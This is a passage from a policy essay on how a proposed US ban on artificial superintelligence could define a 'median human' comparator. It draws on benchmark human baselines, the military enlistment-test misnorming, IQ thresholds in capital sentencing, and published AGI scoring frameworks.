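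A higher percentile of all adults doesn't solve this. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers among roughly 265 million adults, or 0.5 percent. If every lawyer drafts contracts better than every non-lawyer, the weakest lawyer is at the 99.5th percentile of all adults and the median lawyer is at about the 99.75th. Raising the baseline from the 50th percentile to the 99th would still mean comparing the AI with someone who isn't a lawyer.

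The science benchmark GPQA illustrates the gap. Rein and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2023 as a set of difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled non-experts scored 34 percent, even though they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

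Guessing alone would give 25 percent. If the non-experts guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only about 12 percent of the answers. By the same calculation, the experts knew about 53 percent. An AI that knew one answer in five and guessed the others would score 40 percent, enough to beat the non-experts. The typical adult would probably do worse than these non-experts, many of whom were highly trained in another field.

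No survey like the OECD's covers practitioners, so a regulator would have to recruit them. If 50 practitioners spent two hours on each of 200 tasks at $150 an hour, their time would cost $3 million, which a government could afford. Professional licensing exams are a cheaper source of scores, but they measure people who want to enter a profession rather than those who already work in it.

Deciding who counts as a practitioner is harder. Accountants prepare tax returns, but so do millions of people who file their own. If a statute counts everyone who performs the task, the median tax preparer may be an ordinary taxpayer with no training. Counting only paid workers would exclude most people who look after children or elderly relatives. Some tasks, such as writing a polite email, have no distinct profession, so their median practitioner is close to the median adult.

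### People who sat a benchmark

Many claims that an AI has reached "human level" are based on a comparison with the people the benchmark's creators happened to test, not with any of these populations.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from law to medicine, has two human baselines. In the 2021 paper that introduced it, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues reported that crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 34.5 percent. They estimated expert performance at 89.8 percent, but no panel of experts took the whole test. They used the 95th-percentile score on the original exams where it was available, and an educated guess elsewhere. Neither baseline is the median of all adults or of working professionals.

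The ARC-AGI visual-puzzle benchmarks have had several human baselines. In the early versions, solvers work out a hidden rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The original human scores on the first version's private puzzles, 97 and 98 percent, came from two people. *H-ARC* (2024) later gave the public puzzles to randomly assigned online participants, with about ten people per puzzle and three attempts each. For 98.8 percent of the puzzles, at least one participant found the solution. Almost every puzzle is therefore solvable, but this figure doesn't show how many the median participant can solve.

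The second version had a much larger panel. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions with 407 participants from a wide range of occupations, who succeeded in 62 percent of their attempts on the candidate puzzles. For the finished benchmark, the paper gives a success rate of 66 percent when all attempts are pooled and 75 percent when results are grouped by puzzle. It also reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, so the panel's combined score is 100 percent.

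An AI that solved 80 percent of the puzzles would therefore beat the average participant but fall short of the panel. The gap arises mostly because the panel standard pools several people's attempts. If eight people each have a two-thirds chance of solving a puzzle, the probability that at least two succeed is 99.7 percent. A statute that referred to "human performance" on this benchmark would have to specify which figure applied.

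The choice of questions also affects the human score. Chollet and colleagues kept a candidate puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it, which helps explain the perfect combined score. For GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of their benchmark, Rein and colleagues kept questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the non-experts' low score on it is partly a result of that selection. Experts average about 70 percent on the subset, according to Romero and colleagues.

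The choice of population may matter less for some tasks than for others. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance on ARC-AGI-2 and participants' occupation, technical experience or mathematical background. A regulator might therefore get similar medians from accountants and shop assistants on these puzzles, but would be very unlikely to on a test of tax law.

The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the fixed grids with interactive environments that players must explore. Its 486 participants came from the general public, and it compares AI systems' efficiency with that of the median human. The published comparison uses 1,614 completed levels, so it excludes players from the levels they didn't finish. This can raise the standard considerably. If 60 percent of players finish a level, and everyone who fails counts as worse than everyone who finishes, the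 median finisher is at the 70th percentile of all players.

Such problems are common in the human baselines used to evaluate AI. Romero and colleagues, who include Kevin Wei, summarise a 2025 review that Wei wrote with others. The review found that researchers often tested few people or whoever was easiest to recruit, sometimes gave people and AI systems different sets of questions, and often failed to report the uncertainty in the human scores.

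A defendant could challenge a measured median in court if the sample was small or unrepresentative. With a random sample of 30 people, the measured median could plausibly fall anywhere between the 32nd and 68th percentiles of the population. With 407 people, the range narrows to between the 45th and 55th. But a larger sample reduces only random error. If the sample consists of graduate students, testing ten times as many gives a more precise estimate of the median for graduate students, not for the population.

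### Pay, time limits and tools

Even with the right population, the median depends on the conditions under which people take the test. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. That is much more than online studies usually pay, and people who earn nothing extra for a correct answer may not try as hard.

Results from *ARC-AGI-3* suggest that a human median depends partly on how hard people try. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, while unsuccessful ones ended after a median of 5.9. Some players may have found the environment too hard, but others may have given up on one they could have solved. If a regulator's volunteers give up early, the human median falls, and a ban based on it applies to less capable systems.

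Time limits have a similar effect. Suppose the median adult gets 50 percent on a test in half an hour and 70 percent in two hours. An AI that scores 60 percent is above the median under the first limit and below it under the second. The regulator also has to decide how long the AI may run, since a correct answer that takes a week may be of little practical use.

Reporting standards already cover some of these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and the resources and incentives they had. A statute could require the same information, so that a court could at least interpret the human score.

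Tools are the hardest test condition to set fairly. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI the same external tools, but they would also test an AI system together with any tools built into it. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For a ban, testing only the bare model would be riskier, because a developer could keep the model's score below the median by leaving out the search engine and calculator, then add them for customers after the test.

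## How existing law ties a percentile to a population

US law already sets some thresholds by comparing a person with a population. One affects who can join the armed forces, and another affects whether a state may execute a convicted murderer. Both have worked for decades, though with some serious mistakes. They rely on existing tests and procedures, and a law about AI would have to create its own.

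### The 31st percentile of the enlistment test

The U.S. Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024), section 520 of title 10, limits people who score "at or above the tenth percentile and below the thirty-first percentile" on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) to 4 percent of each armed force's new active-duty recruits in a fiscal year. Until December 2023 the limit was 20 percent. The Secretary of Defense can still raise it to as much as 20 percent if a service asks, but must then notify Congress. People without a high-school diploma generally have to reach the 31st percentile to enlist at all.

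Section 520 does not specify whose percentiles it uses, and in that respect it is as incomplete as a bill that refers to "human" performance. But it names a test, and the Defense Department maintains a table that converts each raw score on that test into a percentile of a defined population. Psychologists call such a table the test's norms. *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB)* (Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues, 1980), a report by the group that developed the test, calls raw scores "by themselves meaningless" without norms.

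For more than 30 years, the AFQT's reference population was the US military of the Second World War. The psychologists who built the test considered testing a sample of civilians but decided against it to save money. Instead, they used existing wartime scores, adjusted to represent all 11,694,229 men on duty on 31 December 1944, and assumed that the men available for a mobilisation five or ten years later would be similar.

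### The misnorming of 1976–1980

In January 1976 the services adopted a new common test, the ASVAB, and began to calculate the AFQT score from parts of it. The Navy had wanted to delay the test to check that scores predicted success in training, but the Marine Corps and the Air Force favoured the earlier schedule.

The error came from the norms. Psychologists had linked earlier versions of the AFQT to the 1944 population by giving people both the new test and a wartime one. For the 1976 version, they matched scores to estimates that each service had derived from its own tests. The resulting table made recruits look much more able than they were. Boyer (1981), in *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted*, reproduces the original and corrected values, including these:

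| Correct answers out of 70 | Percentile in the original table | Corrected percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 30 | 17 |
| 39 | 49 | 31 |
| 40 | 54 | 33 |
| 46 | 67 | 50 |
| 60 | 92 | 84 |

A recruit with 39 correct answers seemed almost exactly average but was really at the 31st percentile. If a ban on AI had applied to systems that reached the median score on this test, the faulty table would have set the threshold at 40 correct answers instead of 46. An error in the other direction would have let developers pass the intended limit unnoticed.

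According to *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), test results showed that the latest Marine recruits were the brightest ever, but their drill instructors found them slow. A general asked CNA analyst Bill Sims to investigate. Sims found that low-scoring recruits were getting percentiles 15 to 17 points too high and that some recruiters were coaching applicants. By the time outside testing companies confirmed his results, the four services had taken in about 360,000 people whose scores should have made them ineligible.

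*The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist 1993) cites an estimate that 25.6 percent of the men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980 would not have qualified under the traditional standards. For black men the figure was 41 percent. Boyer studied 12,781 men who joined the Navy in the summer of 1977. Correcting their scores raised the share below the 31st percentile from 3.1 percent to 24.9 percent.

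Angrist writes that the first signs of the error appeared in April 1976, but the services did not adopt fully corrected norms until October 1980. A partial correction in September 1976 had lowered only the higher scores. The Defense Department told the congressional armed services committees about the problem in early 1980, and in September 1980 Congress enacted the limit on low-scoring recruits that is now in section 520. If a similar error in an AI ban went uncorrected for four and a half years, it could affect several generations of models.

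### Who chooses the population

The Defense Department and Congress had also begun to doubt that wartime servicemen were the right comparison for modern recruits. In 1979 they decided to test a new sample, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys, the research programme that supplied the participants. The 1980 Profile of American Youth then tested about 12,000 young men and women. *Screening for Service* (Eitelberg, Laurence and colleagues, 1984) describes this as the first time a nationally representative sample had taken a vocational aptitude test. A Department of Defense table gives the reference population as 25.4 million civilians aged 18 to 23.

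The new norms took effect in October 1984. Section 520 still referred to the 10th and 31st percentiles, but these were now positions among young civilians in 1980 rather than servicemen in 1944. This made little practical difference because, as Angrist notes, the two scales were similar. Under an AI ban, it would matter far more if an agency changed the reference population from all adults to working professionals.

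The services now use norms from a second Profile of American Youth, which the Defense and Labor departments ran in 1997. Interviewers screened about 75,000 households, according to the official ASVAB website. The norm sample for enlistment consists of about 6,000 people who were then aged 18 to 23. A recruit's percentile today therefore ranks them among people who are now in their late forties or early fifties. The fixed year keeps the standard stable, but the "31st percentile" may no longer be the 31st percentile of today's young people.

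Sims and Hiatt (2001), in *Follow-on Analysis of PAY 97 Test Scores*, concluded that even this sample was missing many people at both the top and the bottom of the ability range. The official position is that weighting by age, race, sex and education made the sample representative. A regulator that measured a "median human" for an AI ban should expect similar arguments from opponents with much more money.

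### An IQ of 70 and the margin of error

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing a person with an intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Court left the states to decide who qualifies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains. Alabama, for example, requires a defendant to prove an IQ of 70 or below and serious deficits in everyday functioning, both of which must have appeared before age 18.

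An IQ threshold is also a percentile. On the usual scale, a score of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean, or at about the second percentile. Unlike section 520, Alabama's rule doesn't specify a test, so the examiner's choice of IQ test determines the comparison population.

Florida once treated an IQ score of 70 as a strict limit and refused to consider other evidence of disability from anyone who scored higher. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled this approach unconstitutional because IQ tests are imprecise. If the standard error is 2.5 points, a score of 71 means the person's true score is probably between 66 and 76. A defendant whose score falls within the margin of error must be able to present other evidence of disability, including about everyday functioning. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court applied this reasoning to a score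 of 74, because the lower end of its range was 69.

*Hall* required courts to consider other evidence when a score is too close to the threshold to settle the matter, but it did not raise the threshold to 75. A regulator could likewise consider other evidence about an AI near its trigger, such as whether businesses already trust it to work without supervision.

But an AI law might need to treat doubt differently. In a capital case, the defendant can present more evidence when there is doubt, because an execution can't be reversed. With superintelligence, letting development continue could be the irreversible mistake. Suppose the trigger is the 50th percentile and an AI's measured position is the 48th, with a margin of error from the 44th to the 52nd. A legislature could let the regulator pause development because the top of that range is above the trigger, but allow criminal penalties only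 if the bottom of the range is also above it.

### Which score counts?

The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled how courts may weigh multiple IQ scores. It agreed to decide the question in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the case of Joseph Smith, an Alabama death-row prisoner with scores of 72, 74, 74, 75 and 78. The lower courts had considered these scores together with expert testimony and evidence about his everyday life, and found that he was intellectually disabled. On 21 May 2026 the justices dismissed the case without answering the question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The vote was five to four, according to The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained*.

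Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a concurrence that all parties agreed the Constitution prescribes no single formula. Alabama had suggested several, including the median, the average, the highest score and the overlap between the scores' error ranges.

The choice of formula can decide a case like Smith's. His score of 72 had an error range of 69 to 75, so on that test alone his IQ could have been below 70. The average of his five scores is 74.6. If each test had an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the average would be 3/√5, or about 1.3, and the 95 percent range would be roughly 72 to 77, which excludes 70. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true range is probably wider.

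Retests create a similar problem under section 520, because the share of low-scoring recruits depends on which score is counted. The Navy gives recruits who score below the 31st percentile a three-week course, then retests them. By 31 March 2025, 11.3 percent of the year's Navy recruits were in the restricted range by their enlistment scores, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025). The Navy reported 7.2 percent, using the later scores of recruits who had improved. Both figures exceeded the 4 percent limit, but only the higher one passed the 10 percent mark at which the law requires a formal preparatory course and reports to Congress.

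The inspector general argued that only scores from before enlistment count. The Pentagon's personnel office disagreed, because section 520 does not say which test to use for the calculation. An earlier DoD Inspector General review (2025) found that the Army had let trainees retest after as few as seven days, although its own policy required a six-month wait.

An AI developer can repeat a test far more often than a recruit can. Suppose five runs of the same model put it at the 45th, 48th, 49th, 51st and 53rd percentiles. Under a median-based ban, the model would be illegal if any single run could trigger the ban, but legal if the regulator used the median or average of the runs. A statute would also have to specify whether an earlier score still counts after the developer changes the model.

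### What a percentile rule needs

Neither existing rule is complete, but both specify much more than the definition of superintelligence that the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have published.

| Requirement | Enlistment | Capital sentencing | Published definition in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | the AFQT | an accepted IQ test | none |
| Population | Americans aged 18 to 23 in 1997 | the general population, as sampled by the test's publisher | "human" |
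| Who sets the norms | the Defense Department | test publishers | nobody |
| Scores near the line | no allowance for error in section 520 | other evidence, under *Hall* | no rule |
| Several scores | disputed | no single formula | no rule |

Section 520 can work without an allowance for error because a wrong score for one recruit barely affects a service's total. An AI ban would apply to a handful of systems, and each wrong result could stop a major product or allow a dangerous one, so the ban has a greater need for a rule like the one in *Hall*.

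Congress could most simply fill the other gaps by requiring the new federal department to choose the tests, measure a population that Congress has named, and publish the norms before the ban takes effect. It could also require an independent group to repeat the norming, since repeated studies confirmed the 1976 error.

### Tests designed for people

Even with good norms, a human test would be unsuitable for AI, partly because it can't measure performance far above the human range. The AFQT's percentiles stop at 99, and Fischl and colleagues note that every version up to 1980 had more questions suited to the lower half of the population than to the upper. An AI that answered everything correctly would score at the 99th percentile whether it was slightly better than a bright recruit or vastly better than any human. Such a test could show that an AI had passed the median, but not that it was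 superintelligent.

A test can also measure something different in a machine. The AFQT tests vocabulary and arithmetic to predict how well a recruit will respond to training. Boyer's data give this some support. Among high-school graduates in his Navy sample, 57 percent of those who were properly eligible completed a specialist training course, compared with 19 percent of those who got in because of the norming error. Part of that gap is probably because the Navy also uses test scores to assign recruits to training. The shares still serving were much closer, at 79 and 75 percent.

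These signs are useful because abilities tend to go together in people. A recruit who knows many words will often be good at following complicated instructions. An AI may know the words from training on an enormous amount of text and still fail at a simple job that takes several days. Researchers would have to check separately whether AI systems' scores predict what those systems can do in practice, since testing more humans would not solve this problem. A legislature could reduce the difficulty by basing the test on the work itself, such as preparing a tax return, instead of on an ability that usually accompanies it in people.

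Incentives also affect scores. Fischl and colleagues report that during the draft, many men tried to get low scores to avoid service, whereas volunteers tried to do well. A developer facing a ban has the same incentive as a reluctant draftee, and might test its model with poor instructions or too little time. A capital defendant also benefits from a low score, which is one reason old records can be valuable. Two of Smith's scores came from school records made long before he had any reason to fail. A regulator could likewise compare a developer's official results with the scores it advertised to customers.

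## Whether AI has passed the median adult, and how far above it the expert line lies

The best AI systems have probably passed the median adult on most cognitive tasks that people do by reading and writing. Nobody has shown this for cognitive tasks in general, because no one has tested both AI systems and a representative sample of adults on a broad range of them. The evidence is a disputed argument that human-level AI already exists, a set of test scores from 2025, and results on individual benchmarks. A ban with a threshold of "most tasks" might already apply, but one with a threshold of "virtually all tasks" probably would not, since AI still fails at some things that nearly every adult can do.

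### The claim that human-level AI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The four scholars, who work in philosophy, data science, linguistics and cognitive science, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then ask how much of this ability people expect of any one person.

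No individual can do every cognitive task, and even specialists make mistakes in their own fields. Chen and colleagues therefore think that, to count as generally intelligent, an AI needs only to perform strongly in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It doesn't have to be perfect, work like a human brain or exceed human abilities.

They grade the evidence in three tiers, which Johnson describes in a University of California article about the essay:

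- The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the real people.
- The second tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields.
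- The third tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers.

Their standard is lower than a median comparator in one important way, because they credit individual people with general intelligence, and half of all people are below the median on any given task. An AI could therefore meet their standard and still do worse than the median adult at most things. The second tier makes up some of the difference, because the median adult can't win an olympiad medal. But it covers a small and rather academic part of what adults do, and a regulator would need scores for the rest.

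They also say that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, and that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. That may be enough for a concept, but a criminal statute has to deal with the cases in between.

### Which objections would matter under a ban?

Several critics object to inferring intelligence from behaviour. Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that people attribute intelligence to one another because they have no other explanation for what people do, whereas they can explain what LLMs do, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to judge a system by the signs of thought its designers trained it to produce. In a comment on Daily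 Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent.

These critics may be right about intelligence, but their objections would hardly help a developer under a ban that compares performance. The Sanders–Casar definition refers to human "cognitive performance and capabilities", so a look-up table that outperformed people would presumably meet it. The objections would matter more under a definition like the one in the sponsors' first press release, which mentioned systems that "surpass human intelligence".

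Objections about reliability are more relevant. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a system copes with unfamiliar or uncertain situations. They describe an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. A regulator would find the AI about as good as people if it scored only the final ratings, but not if it also scored confidence.

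Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite workplace studies from 2023, several generations of models ago, to show that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job.

A third group of objections concerns breadth. The philosopher Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues begin with "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" but later dismiss tasks that need a body as irrelevant. Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them. Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers only when asked.

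A statute could settle both points through the tasks it lists. An oracle would fail items such as looking after a toddler or noticing unprompted that a project has gone wrong, but it may pass every item on a list made up only of questions.

*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a simpler objection to asking whether AI has passed the median adult. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have passed the median adult in some abilities and not in others. A regulator would then want a separate score for each ability.

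### Scores against a "well-educated adult"

*A Definition of AGI* provides such scores. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper's 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

McGrew helped develop the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which organises human abilities into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists derived the theory from statistical patterns in more than a century of tests, and most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it, adapted human tests for each, and made each worth 10 points out of 100.

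| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, planning, finding hidden rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
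| Long-term memory storage | remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising and generating images, mental rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech recognition, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 57 on a scale where, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, 100 represents somebody "highly proficient" who has mastered every tested ability. That is a higher standard than having a degree. Their sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, which many graduates couldn't answer. The score doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57 percent of adults, or that it does 57 percent of what an adult can do.

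"A Definition of AGI" gives no total for a typical adult, so its scores can't show whether GPT-5 had passed the median. Suppose the median adult would get 6 points for knowledge, 8 for reading and writing, 3 for mathematics and 9 for each of the other seven abilities, for a total of 80 out of 100. GPT-5 scores higher than this adult on the three academic subjects and lower on the other seven abilities, so a ban on AI that passes the median adult on "most domains" would not cover it. A ban that counted tasks could easily cover it if the list contained more essays and equations than memory and vision exercises.

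The total also depends on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a sum can hide a crippling weakness, because a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory storage would still have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a range of averages that give low scores more influence. If *s*ᵢ is the score on ability *i* as a fraction of full marks, each average has the form

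AGI_*p* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the measure is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 percent. With *p* = ½, it scores 49 percent. As *p* approaches zero, so does the score, because GPT-5 gets zero on memory storage. Improving the weakest ability therefore raises the score more when *p* is below 1. If GPT-5 earned half marks for memory storage, its ordinary average would rise by 5 points, but its average at *p* = ½ would rise by 10.

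Any single number for AI has a similar problem, because it is much less informative if the AI's abilities aren't correlated the way people's are. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the literature on human testing.

### Has anyone scored the newer models?

Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a total score for any model after GPT-5. Their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still took its frontier scores from their 2025 table. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concluded in June 2026 that AI did not meet the well-educated-adult standard, but this conclusion was based on the systems of 2025.

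The tests describe tasks rather than provide a fixed dataset, so anyone could grade a newer model by hand. Different graders might reach different totals, which would be a serious weakness if a statute relied on the tests.

The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). As a rough projection, it would reach 100 in early 2029 at that rate. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect most of the remaining distance to need only business-as-usual research and engineering. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. But memory storage did not improve at all between the two models, which a straight line through the totals doesn't show. Reasoning has improved fastest since then, but full marks for it would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60.

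### What people said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 brought the most prominent claim so far that AGI had arrived. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Asked whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model."

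Other reports range from cautious to definite. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes Brockman as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman told journalists Astra qualifies as AGI. Definitions of AGI differ so widely that a regulator could not use any of these statements as a finding.

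Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's interactive puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

By this measure, the AI has passed the median person who finishes a level. However, Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* quotes the foundation's statement that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In the same article, a researcher named Walsh says the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only a part of human intelligence.

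Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra is AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, co-wrote both the reply to Chen and colleagues and *A Definition of AGI*, so he has endorsed a test that could prove him wrong. Nobody has published Astra's results on that test.

### Where AI still falls below typical adults

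Astra scored only 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software, which treats every company's models alike. Its best result, 99.9 percent, came with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. This software preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

A person who plays a game for an hour remembers the first ten minutes without outside help. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds for missing abilities "capability contortions" and argue that they make AI look more general than it is. One example is loading weeks of documents into a model's working memory because it can't store them long term. This is expensive and eventually fails as the material grows. As with search engines and calculators, the legal result would depend on whether regulators tested the model with or without the software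 that compensates for its missing memory.

Vision is another weak area. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI is surpassing human-level performance on many benchmarks, yet the best model it covers reads analogue clocks correctly only about half the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. Few adults would regard telling the time as a test of intelligence, so a drafter might leave it off a list of cognitive tasks.

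In the same report, robots' success rate on household tasks is about 12 percent. Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence exclude physical skills, so this rate would matter only under a law with a broader definition. The boundary between physical and cognitive skills is not entirely clear, though, because clearing a table also requires a person to recognise objects, plan the order in which to move them and notice when something is about to fall.

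AI also remains weak at some kinds of planning, as the 2026 study of workplace abilities found, and at recognising when there isn't enough evidence for an answer. Typical adults are far from perfect at either, and without their scores on the same tasks it's hard to say whether current AI is below the median adult or only below the standard people hope for.

Any list of things that nearly all adults do better than AI may go out of date quickly. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. Two months before Astra, somebody could reasonably have included exploring an unfamiliar environment on such a list.

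### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) makes an influential argument that AI could pass the best human soon after it passes the median adult. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, although people imagine them at opposite ends.

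His reason is that building a complex organ takes many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. A complex design can therefore persist only if nearly everyone has it, so Einstein's brain must have had the same basic design as anyone else's, with small variations. An AI that improves steadily would take a long time to reach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein's soon afterwards, which people would see as a sudden jump.

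AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared this idea with the history of particular tasks in a series of pages including *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It found that AI often spent decades within the range of human performance.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than any human | about 49 years |
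| Go | beginner to better than any human | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | beginner to top professional | about 21 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | just below expert to expert | about 10 years |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | untrained person to trained person | about 3 years |

These histories are strong evidence against the prediction of a sudden jump on every task. A trigger set at the median adult's ability in chess alone would have applied decades before any program could beat the world champion, since the median adult plays at about a beginner's level.

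Chess results are weaker evidence about general intelligence. Chess programs of the 1970s improved through faster hardware and hand-written rules, and nobody expected them to learn anything else. Two people with almost identical brains can differ enormously at chess because one has practised for 20 years. Human performance can therefore vary widely even when brain design varies little.

The time between two legal thresholds for AI depends on how far apart they are and how fast AI improves. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 10 points in every 11 games. If a casual player is rated 1,000 and the world champion 2,800, a program that gains 40 rating points a year takes 45 years to get from one level to the other, while one that gains 400 a year takes four and a half. AI Impacts measured how long AI took to cross such gaps in the past,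 but progress has since sped up on many tasks.

### From the average to the top on ARC-AGI-2

AI systems recently passed the human average much faster on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize usually puts that average at about 60 percent. In May 2025, the best AI systems in Chollet and colleagues' paper scored 3.0 percent. By February 2026, the leading published results included one of 72.9 percent. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported the company's own figure of 95.0 percent for the new model.

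AI therefore went from far below the average test-taker to above it in at most nine months. If scores had risen at a steady rate between May and February, they would have passed 60 percent around mid-December 2025. Seven months after the February result, AI was within 5 points of a perfect score.

The scores rose unevenly. A table by IntuitionLabs lists Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6 percent that February. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded 85.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. IntuitionLabs also lists two systems that combine a model with extra software, at 95.1 and 97.9 percent by April. If those systems count, AI reached Astra's level about five months earlier.

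When AI passed the average person also depends on which average is used. The system that scored 72.9 percent beat the human panel's pooled success rate of 66 percent but not the 75 percent found by grouping results by puzzle.

The top of the human range is even less certain, because the panel's combined score of 100 percent doesn't show how well the best participant would have done on the whole set. Astra is already ahead of everyone on the panel if that person would have scored 90 percent, but not if they would have scored 98 percent.

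This crossing may also have been unusually quick because ARC-AGI-2 is a well-known benchmark. Laboratories report their scores on it at product launches and have good reason to train for that kind of puzzle. Progress could be much slower on tasks that no one advertises, such as handling a tenant's complaint. A legislature should therefore assume that the gap could be less than a year, as it was on ARC-AGI-2, or decades, as it was in chess.

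### How the comparator changes forecasts

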